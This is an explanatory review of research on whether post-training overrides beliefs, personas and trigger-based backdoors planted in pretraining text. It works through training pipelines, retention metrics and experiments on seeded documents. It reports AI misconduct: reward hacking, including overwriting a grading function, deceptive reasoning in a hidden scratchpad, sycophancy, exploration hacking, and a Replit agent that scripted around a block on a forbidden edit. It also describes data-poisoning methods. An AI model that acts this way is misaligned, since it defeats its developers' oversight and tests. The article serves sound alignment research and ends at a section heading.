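# Can post-training cheaply override beliefs and personas seeded in pretraining data?

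## How training stages shape a model, and what counts as overriding

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. Anyone can try to influence future models by publishing text where a developer's crawler will collect it. The effect of that text depends on what survives post-training. Researchers disagree about what survives, partly because they use "override" for several different outcomes.

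### The stages in order

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best-documented recent training pipeline, and the institute has published all of the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Of these, 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from program code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. Larger developers use more data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and it learns to imitate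 every sort of writer and character in the corpus, including fictional AIs.

Developers filter web text heavily before training on it. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, and filtering out spam, repetition and non-English text left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that by two thirds, and removing near-copies left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the pages for quality so that better ones could appear more often in the training mix. Because of the deduplication, posting the same page ten thousand times would get roughly one copy into such a corpus, while ten thousand differently worded pages might all get through.

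Midtraining is a shorter stage of text prediction on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. For Olmo 3, midtraining meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in this text, so the boundary with post-training is blurry. The proportions of the stages also vary a lot between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training for SmolLM3, another open model, and 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion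 for Olmo 3. In both cases, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The model that exists just before post-training is called the base model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model sees example prompts with the desired responses. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, except that only the assistant's tokens count, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes for the earlier OLMo 2. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples. Well over a third were maths and nearly a third were code, while about 90,000 (4%) concerned safety and 290 concerned the model's own identity. Other companies' models wrote many of the responses, which can introduce dispositions of their own. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mentioned other developers or whose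 reasoning reflected Chinese political values too strongly.

Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked better than the other. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, measured against the model's starting probabilities. The Olmo 3 reasoning models were trained on 200,000 pairs, with the preferred responses written by a fairly strong model and the rejected ones by a much weaker model. Because the training signal comes from the difference between the two responses, a mistaken belief that both share gets almost no correction.

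Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses and rewards the good ones. For maths, a program compares the answer with a reference. For code, it runs tests, and for open-ended chat, a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1. RL for Olmo 3's reasoning models used about 105,000 prompts in maths, coding, precise instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. RL puts no direct pressure on a seeded disposition that never affects the score. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which would tend to preserve whatever was already in it. OLMo 2's recipe includes a small penalty of this kind, which Olmo 3's developers dropped.

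Ettinger and colleagues' scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (parameters are the adjustable weights) give some idea of what each step changes. The last column gives the scores after the developers continued the same RL for three more weeks.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
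| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

General knowledge scores hardly change, while maths and instruction-following scores rise. The safety score rose by about 18 points during RL, mostly in the extra three weeks, even though none of the prompts were chosen for safety. The chat prompts and the model that graded the responses may have contributed. Post-training can evidently change behaviour it does not target, so it is risky to predict its effects from what it contains.

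Post-training also has no standard recipe. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia runs RL on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, then on human preferences. DeepSeek-V4's developers train separate specialists by SFT and RL, then train a single model to match them. Post-training has also grown. DeepSeek used 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours on it, about 0.2%, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Olmo 3 took some 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a significant increase in post-training compute over Nvidia's previous model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Those models are tiny, but the direction matters because an experiment with a light post-training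 stage may understate what a current commercial pipeline would override.

### What people can seed

Seeding means placing text where it will enter a training corpus, to shape what a model believes or how it behaves. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it states the claim, reasons from it and acts on it across many contexts, regardless of what happens inside the model.

The simplest thing to seed is a factual belief. If several travel pages give the wrong opening year for a town's railway station, the model repeats that year and uses it to work out the station's age. Text can also seed an opinion or value. If columnists and forum users insist that buying a home is always wiser than renting, the model's advice to a tenant leans towards buying. A persona is the consistent character that a model displays when it answers as an assistant, and stories in which AI assistants hide their own mistakes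 could seed one. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, if planted pages always pair a certain printer's model number with praise for one repair shop, the model recommends that shop whenever a question includes the number, and otherwise answers normally.

Post-training examples bear on these to very different degrees. Every example shows an assistant at work, so all of them bear on the persona, if only indirectly, but almost none will mention the railway station. Opinions fall in between, since a developer may well include examples about elections and none about mortgages. Ordinary post-training prompts don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the behaviour never comes up for correction. Testers measure the backdoor by attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the seeded behaviour appears, so they need to know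 the trigger.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a role, such as an AI assistant. Seeding a persona shifts that distribution before post-training begins.

In practice the categories overlap. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about AI dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes, either by the rules of a fictional charter or for maximum profit. These documents combine facts about an invented world, a value and something close to a persona.

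### How strong an override is

Suppose the model with the seeded habit of hiding its mistakes admits them after post-training. This could mean that the habit no longer shows in ordinary use, when people make common requests similar to those in post-training. That result is the easiest to obtain and check, and it may be enough for a shop assistant or a homework helper.

A developer who gives the model access to a company's servers needs more, namely that the habit stays away in situations that post-training never covered. Baines and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. The training examples may cover too few contexts for the model to generalise well from them. Or the examples may fit more than one motive: if the charter's choice of ship is also the most profitable one in every example, good answers cannot reveal which rule the model has picked up. Only a case where charter and profit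 conflict will separate them, and chatting with the model about its principles is a poor substitute. (In one of their comparisons, two models that talked about the charter in much the same way made very different choices.)

The most demanding standard for overriding a habit is that further training cannot bring it back. Suppression only stops the habit from showing, while removal leaves nothing that later training or a new context could revive. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further, but it also matters when developers retrain their own models. Questioning the finished model cannot establish whether the habit was removed. A tester has to train the seeded model and an unseeded one a little further in the same way, then see whether the habit appears sooner in the seeded model. A negative result covers only the data that the tester tried.

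### Controls and retention

An unseeded model may also hide its mistakes, because it has read plenty of ordinary web text about people and machines that do so. To find out what the seeded text contributed, experimenters need a control model trained the same way but without that text. Tice and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI, then gave them all identical post-training on about 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs. Any systematic difference that remains must come from the earlier stages. Each base model took around 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and adding a control can double the compute required. Baines and colleagues used less compute by starting from existing pretrained models and seeding them in midtraining. Their control got the same amount of midtraining text on unrelated subjects, so extra training alone could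 not explain a difference.

The measured effect of seeded data depends on which control model is used. Tice and colleagues trained one baseline on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and the two behaved differently even before post-training. Comparing a seeded model with the first baseline measures the effect of adding the seeded data to the web as it is, while comparing it with the second also includes the effect of the AI discussion already on the web.

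With a control in hand, one can compute retention, the gap between seeded and control model after post-training divided by the gap before it:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where *s* and *c* are the rates of the behaviour in the seeded and the control model. Zero means that no measurable trace of the seeding is left, and 1 means that post-training did not narrow the gap at all. The value can be negative, if the seeded model ends up below the control, as happened in one comparison by Tice and colleagues.

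In an invented example, post-training cuts the seeded model's rate of misbehaviour in tests from 60% to 15%, and the control's from 40% to 10%. Someone who thinks that post-training overrides seeding will point out that the seeded model now misbehaves far less than the control did originally. Someone who thinks that seeding persists will point to the gap between the two models, which has shrunk from 20 points to 5. Retention is therefore 25%, and over a million conversations like those in the tests, the seeding would still account for 50,000 additional cases of misbehaviour. Both have the numbers right, but the first person is judging whether the product is acceptable and the second whether planting the text had an effect.

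The retention figure also depends on measuring gaps in percentage points. In the example, post-training cut both rates by exactly three quarters. The seeded model still misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the control, as it did at the start, so measured as a ratio, the effect of seeding hasn't shrunk. On a log-odds scale, which statisticians often prefer for rates near 0% or 100%, retention is about 57%. None of these measures is uniquely correct. But retention in points will tend to look small whenever post-training pushes every model towards zero, and when the initial gap is only a few points, noise in the tests can change it greatly. A retention figure therefore needs the four underlying rates next to it.

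### Three meanings of "cheap"

Even if post-training could completely override a seeded disposition, seeding would not be harmless if the override took too many resources to perform routinely. One such resource is extra training data, so it matters whether correcting a disposition takes a few hundred examples or a share of the corpus comparable to the seeded text, and whether the standard training mix already contains the right examples.

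A narrow correction could also weaken a model's other abilities. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on precise instruction following alone, higher scores on that skill came with lower scores for general chat. Mixing in other tasks avoided the trade-off. Anyone who calls an override cheap should therefore report ordinary benchmark scores from before and after it.

Overriding what a model learned in pretraining also requires finding out what needs correcting, which people easily overlook. Ettinger and colleagues drew their SFT safety examples from three existing collections. Tice and colleagues, who used the same three, point out that these deal mostly with misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas their own seeded text dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of the compute budget while the Olmo team developed its 7-billion-parameter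 model, even though the team already knew which abilities it wanted to measure. A few hundred corrective examples might remove the printer backdoor without harming anything else, but someone would first have to suspect a problem involving the printer.

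## Three views of what post-training does to a pretrained model

Developers rarely know which habits their training text has seeded, so it matters which ones ordinary post-training overrides without targeting them. Some researchers expect post-training to determine nearly all of an assistant's values, while others expect defaults from pretraining to last. A newer view, from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is that post-training picks and adjusts a character the model already learned from text, which could make each of the other two views right in some cases.

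### Post-training decides

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers. Some readers objected that future models would train on the scenario and might act it out. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025). It accepts that such an effect can occur when conditions are exactly right, but considers pretraining a minority influence on a model's values. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which ordinary post-training mostly undid a cheating habit that fake documents had seeded.

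The group points out that Claude 4, Anthropic's model at the time, mostly acted as the helpful and honest assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator, despite all the films and novels about murderous robots. If post-training outweighs pretraining in today's chatbots, the group sees no reason for that to reverse in more capable systems.

One possible reason, suggested by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, is that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when it is far enough from anything post-training covered. The commenter's example is chatbots that encourage users' delusions and tell them to sleep less and stop taking their medication, much as a scheming flatterer like Iago might. The group would presumably blame the same behaviour on training that rewarded flattery. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a control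 model trained without any text about Iago.

There is better evidence that a post-trained model can still play characters from its pretraining data. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, stopping just before it named a secret goal. The model continued with making paperclips, the stock goal of runaway AIs in takeover stories. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. A defender of the AI Futures position can reply that the testers introduced the secret goal themselves, and that as post-training grows, it will cover more of the situations a model meets. Both points are fair, although no training set covers everything that users will try.

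The group also points to quirks such as Claude's seeming to share its maker's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people on the internet care less about and most fictional robots don't care about at all. Even unwanted habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often reflect what post-training rewarded than what the pretraining text contained. But Marks and colleagues give counterexamples that are hard to imagine a developer rewarding on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, in a navy blazer and red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did.

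One could answer that these are quirks of style, which a developer could train away if it wanted to. The argument from Claude's interests is also weak because a company can shape its model through selected text as well as through post-training. Anthropic, for example, has trained models on stories about admirable AIs during midtraining. An interest in animal rights that matches the company's own could have come from either the selected text or post-training.

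The group expects the influence of post-training to grow with its budget. Drawing on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, it forecast that reasoning training would rise from 1–10% of compute in 2025 to 50% by 2026. This is hard to check because developers seldom publish the split. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called spending on RL "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. That September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* still described post-training as a small portion of the total, though it was growing much faster than pretraining. Epoch expected that pace to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up so much of the budget that tripling post-training would nearly triple the total.

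Post-training seems to have taken more than half the compute for at least one model. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model. The post claims the same of leading developers in general, but one specialised coding model isn't enough evidence for that. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 16% of training time. So the forecast got the direction right, and 50% is believable for some models but unconfirmed for the industry.

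Even a confirmed share of compute would not show how much a training stage influences values. The AI Futures Project admits that it knows of no formal argument connecting the two. Much of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts, and a long attempt at a coding problem may yield only a pass or a fail. A thousand times more of that training need not teach the assistant whether to hide its mistakes. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from post-training alone. That shows how much post-training can add, but it also means that every one of those models would have started with anything seeded in GPT-4o's pretraining.

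The group's last main argument is that any one text is a tiny share of the pretraining corpus. The web already holds thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, and millions about good and bad people. This would be true even if post-training did nothing. It gives someone who has written one scenario a reason not to worry, but it is a much weaker argument when someone publishes thousands of differently worded pages or picks a subject nobody else writes about.

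The group concedes something similar in its footnotes. If its scenario came true in detail, a model might identify with the AI in that story rather than with R2-D2. One expert it consulted worried more about research papers that describe a specific, named model, since a later model might take itself to be the one described. The group suggests this may partly explain why xAI has had trouble removing unwanted personalities from its assistant, Grok.

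Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised a problem with its main premise that both kinds of post-training matter more than pretraining. RL can only reward behaviour that a model tries. If pretraining made a model capable enough, it could stop RL from reinforcing a behaviour its developers want by deliberately never trying it, a strategy known as exploration hacking. The commenter thought this very unlikely, because developers are running out of text and more pretraining may not bring large gains in ability.

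The AI Futures Project is still not optimistic about values. It expects long training on hard tasks to produce new drives, such as a desire for success and power. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a critical file despite orders not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. On this view, RL could override a seeded disposition, good or bad, and replace it with something worse.

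### Pretraining sets lasting defaults

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that it was worth testing whether a model that learns to predict text about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. He wants developers to change how they train models. He doesn't want people to stop writing about the risks of AI, and he doubts that their silence would make a difference among trillions of tokens.

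The effect requires a model to turn descriptions into behaviour without seeing any demonstrations. Small-scale experiments had already shown that models can do this. Berglund and colleagues (2023), as described by Marks and colleagues, trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it could tell that it was being evaluated.

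A sceptic can object that these experiments trained a model on one claim in concentrated form, with nothing in the training data to contradict it. A real corpus also contains text about helpful computers and kind robots. The AI Futures Project raises this objection to seeded-document experiments in general, because fine-tuning on a document makes it far more salient than it would be in the middle of a web crawl. Turner agreed that it would be more interesting to scatter such text randomly through a pretraining mix and see whether the effect stayed strong.

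The model also has to apply the descriptions to itself. Post-training makes this connection by teaching the model early on that the assistant is an AI. Whatever the corpus associates with AIs then becomes relevant to how the assistant should act. But the corpus includes several sorts of AI, and developers who tell the model it is an AI usually also tell it that it is helpful, so it isn't obvious which associations will most affect its behavior.

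Some critics think this doesn't matter, because a capable enough system would work out deception for itself, however clean its training text. Turner is concerned with whether a system is inclined to deceive, rather than whether it knows how. Most people know how to lie to their employer, but it still matters whether their upbringing made lying normal. But if a capable system would also develop bad goals on its own through RL, as the AI Futures Project expects, cleaner text would only delay the problem.

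The last premise is that these inclinations outlast post-training. Tice and colleagues give a reason to suspect so. Pretraining usually accounts for most of the compute and most of the information a model sees, and some work suggests that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. The difference in volume isn't enough to establish the premise, since Olmo 3's post-training, tiny by comparison, turned a program that continues web pages into one that answers questions. A defender can reply that this change is easy because the base model already knows what a helpful answer looks like, whereas post-training doesn't push the model to change a disposition it never covers.

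When Turner wrote, nobody had shown that the effect appears when the text makes up a realistic share of a pretraining corpus, or that it survives the post-training of a commercial assistant. It was also unclear how capable a model must be before it applies training text about AIs to itself. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself says self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

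According to the AI Futures Project, his proposed remedies include filtering out the harmful text and adding more text about well-behaved AIs. He also suggests conditional pretraining, which labels documents so that a developer can later ask the model for text like the good ones, and gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to one part of the network. The AI Futures Project supports this research as a fallback, reasoning that if bad stories can make a model worse, a million stories about cooperative AIs should make it better.

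### Post-training selects and refines a character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, combines ideas that others had discussed for years. A base model can continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel between invented colleagues, and to do that well it has to represent what each speaker wants and believes. The assistant is another such character. Even before post-training, a developer can get a crude assistant by giving the base model a dialogue and having it write the assistant's lines. On this view, post-training fills in that character's traits, and the post-trained model still works by predicting what the character would write.

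*The persona selection model* puts this more formally. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible characters for the assistant: it may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. Characters that would have given the desired response gain weight, and characters that would have responded differently lose it. What remains is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which character appears. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule:

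$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, *P(h)* is its weight after pretraining, and *D* is the set of post-training examples, each with a prompt *x* and a response *y*.

Suppose that after pretraining on seeded stories, the odds are 1 to 9 that the assistant is a character who hides mistakes rather than an honest one. Training on ten thousand maths problems that both characters would solve in the same way doesn't change the odds. Training on ten examples in which the assistant admits an error does. If the honest character would write each of these responses with probability 0.9 and the concealer with probability 0.3, each example divides the odds by three, and after ten they are about 1 to 530,000. So post-training can override the trait with very few examples, provided the two characters would respond to them differently.

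But a character who admits mistakes in conversation and hides them when working on a company's servers would fit the ten examples exactly as well as the honest character does. So neither these examples nor a hundred thousand more of the same kind would be evidence against the dishonest character.

Under the formula, measured retention also depends on the scale used. Suppose the control model, trained without the seeded stories, started at odds of 1 to 99. The same ten examples divide its odds by the same factor, so the seeded model's odds of having the concealing character are still 11 times the control's, though both are now negligible. If post-training only reweighted characters, retention would therefore be complete in log-odds but close to zero in percentage points. Actual training needn't follow the formula, and Marks and colleagues think the literal version is somewhat too strong.

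Their first kind of evidence is that training on one thing can change behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training made a malicious character more likely. The same code didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because complying with a request isn't a sign of malice. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Owain Evans, who studies such effects, discussed a further case on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. Researchers trained a model on Hitler's preferences, such as his favourite soup and composer, and it began to identify as him, even though a safety audit of the individual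 examples would have found nothing wrong.

Such results are easy to explain after the fact. If training on insecure code had produced no malice, someone could have said that most people who write insecure code are just careless, and counted that in the theory's favour too. The opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names, since few modern writers use them. Still, predictions made before an experiment would be much stronger evidence than explanations found afterwards.

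The behavioural evidence for the theory includes the paperclips, the navy blazer and Claude's human ancestors. Errors that no human character would make seem to count against it. A model may claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or answer "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then correct itself. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of the program that imitates the character, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that doesn't look human could be explained as poor imitation.

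The third kind of evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers can break this activity down into features, patterns that respond to particular concepts, and most features found in a base model still work after post-training. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a feature that strongly controls the malicious behaviour of fine-tuned models, and found that it also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards their view. Post-training also produces some new features, several of which concern refusals,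 but new features made up under 1% in one comparison.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. RLHF Book, an online course on post-training, lists three possibilities: post-training may conceal a stable agent, select among characters, or construct a default character in a system that has no single self. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the underlying model has alien goals and merely plays the assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system, with no goals of its own, and all of the agency belongs to the character. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even though no single character has that aim.

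One of their experiments counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude likes and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about even odds. Post-training had evidently changed more than what the model writes as the assistant. This might mean that the underlying model has new goals, or just that the assistant's traits carried over into other text.

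Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make AIs less like characters in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they don't rule it out. If it happens, evidence about seeded personas in lightly post-trained models will become a worse guide to commercial models.

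*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a related account of what post-training can draw on when the target is a skill. It distinguishes whether a base model ever produces a complete solution to a task within a feasible number of attempts from whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, RL makes the successful attempts more common. If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, RL may have nothing to reward. If it can't carry out the steps, the developer probably has to teach them first. In tests on three small models with artificial tasks, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this problem.

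The same logic plausibly applies to personas, though Qu doesn't discuss them. RL can't reward a form of honesty that the model never produces, but supervised examples can teach it by showing it directly.

### Where the views part

On all three views, training on examples of an assistant admitting its mistakes will make it admit more of them. The views also give little reason to expect that training on maths problems would correct a false belief about the year a railway station opened, and the AI Futures Project's argument is about values rather than facts. They differ on traits that post-training affects only indirectly. If good conduct in ordinary chats generalises to unsupervised work on a server, the AI Futures Project's confidence is justified for most of what someone seeding pretraining data might attempt. Turner's worry is justified only if good conduct generalises poorly, or at least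 unevenly.

The AI Futures Project expects more post-training to reduce the pretraining corpus's influence by itself. The persona selection model implies that a few examples can be enough if they distinguish between the rival characters, and that even a vast number can fail if they don't. An experiment that only lengthens post-training therefore tests something different from one that varies the content of the examples.

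The problem is worse when a behavior depends on a trigger. A backdoor like the printer one stays hidden throughout post-training, so we can learn little about it from evidence that assistants don't act like film robots in normal use.

The views also differ on what would be left after a successful override. The AI Futures Project's argument depends only on the assistant behaving as its developers intended. If post-training works by reweighting characters, the unwanted ones remain in the model with very little weight, and a prompt or further training that favours them could bring them back.

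## Negative and positive portrayals of AI, followed by ordinary assistant training

The most direct test of these views is to train a model on text that portrays AIs as behaving well or badly, give the model ordinary assistant training, and compare it with a control model. Anthropic researchers did this in early 2025 with a concentrated set of documents about Claude. A year later, Tice and colleagues did it with documents spread throughout a pretraining run. The results seem to conflict, partly because the two teams' post-training addressed different things.

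### Documents about a model that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training on text that only discusses a behaviour can make a model more likely to adopt it. They chose reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might rig the test that checks it. This is the experiment that the AI Futures Project cites.

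The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In the pro-hacking set, Claude cheats whenever it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the anti-hacking set, Claude never cheats and the environments are secure. Neither set demonstrates cheating, and both use reward-hacking vocabulary about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models probably comes from the documents' claims. The pro-hacking set is larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, but this probably mattered little because most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

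The researchers trained several base models on one set or the other, then gave them small office tasks with a temptation to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of its responses without training on either set, 9.1% after training on the pro-hacking documents and 3.5% after training on the anti-hacking ones. For the base version of Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Not every model followed this pattern, and some of the criteria for cheating were so loose that an honest response could meet them.

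The models' reasoning changed more than their behaviour. Each model wrote notes in a scratchpad it was told was hidden from oversight. In the largest model, the share of responses with explicit reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the pro-hacking documents and to 2.2% after the anti-hacking ones. The smaller increase was apparently because some anti-hacking documents presented serving the user as the best way to earn reward.

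Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models different kinds of post-training. The lightest, RL that rewarded only correct answer formatting, left the seeded tendencies in place. The pro-hacking model cheated, deceived and flattered more than the others, and it tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for the unseeded model.

More realistic training used either SFT on example conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless responses, with more than one version of each. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or within error of zero. All but one also removed the extra deception. The exception, an RL version, left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%, compared with a baseline of 0.1%.

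Milder effects were harder to remove. The pro-hacking model still cheated slightly more than the unseeded one after every kind of training, though some of these differences may be noise. The anti-hacking documents still reduced cheating after RL but had no effect after SFT. For sycophancy about politics, SFT on Anthropic's production mix removed the effect of both sets, while the other kinds of training left some effect from one set or the other. SFT probably worked better because it trains on responses from an outside source, whereas RL trains on the model's own responses, which already reflect the seeding. Hu and colleagues expect SFT followed by RL, the usual commercial sequence, to leave less of the effect than either stage alone.

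The AI Futures Project concludes from this that reward hacking "drops precipitously" after any training that addresses behaviour. A footnote mentions the leftover deception, but the post doesn't mention the effects on sycophancy. It also treats the anti-hacking model as the control, which overstates the effect of the seeding. In the largest model, the initial gap is 5.6 points against the anti-hacking model but 4.4 against the model trained on neither set. The conclusion still holds for the behaviours a developer would worry about most.

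But in a follow-up experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that hardly reasoned about reward after SFT and trained them with RL in a toy environment that rewarded cheating as well as proper solutions. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. SFT had evidently hidden the disposition without removing its influence on later learning. An environment with an exploitable flaw rewards cheating even when developers don't intend it to.

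Hu and colleagues also put all the documents at the end of pretraining, right before post-training, and acknowledge that this made the claims artificially salient. The AI Futures Project raises the same objection and notes that salience might also make a tendency easier to train away. If so, documents spread thinly through pretraining would have a smaller effect at first but a more durable one.

### Portrayals scattered through pretraining

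Tice and colleagues (ICML 2026) scattered the documents this way. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining mix included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the format of the later tests.

One model was trained on unfiltered web text. For another, a blocklist removed every document that contained a name such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, or both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including plenty of harmless text, and the researchers replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data in each stage (5.5 billion tokens in all). One model's synthetic documents were news articles, research papers, lecture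 transcripts and stories about AIs that give in to a temptation to misbehave, while the other's were about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer one good and one bad option. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents with a bad ending and as many with a good one. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

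Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, so existing writing about AI seems to make models behave worse, at least on this test. The negative documents raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and the positive ones cut it to 9%. On the held-out textbook questions, which the documents hadn't been written for, the rates were 40% for ordinary text, 22% for filtered text, 40% with the negative documents and 6% with the positive ones. The positive documents therefore worked almost as well on these questions, while the negative ones had no effect.

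The 51% is weak evidence that the negative documents gave the model a bad character, because a model choosing at random would pick the bad option about 50% of the time. Random choice can't explain the 9%. The questions are easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

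### What SFT and preference training left

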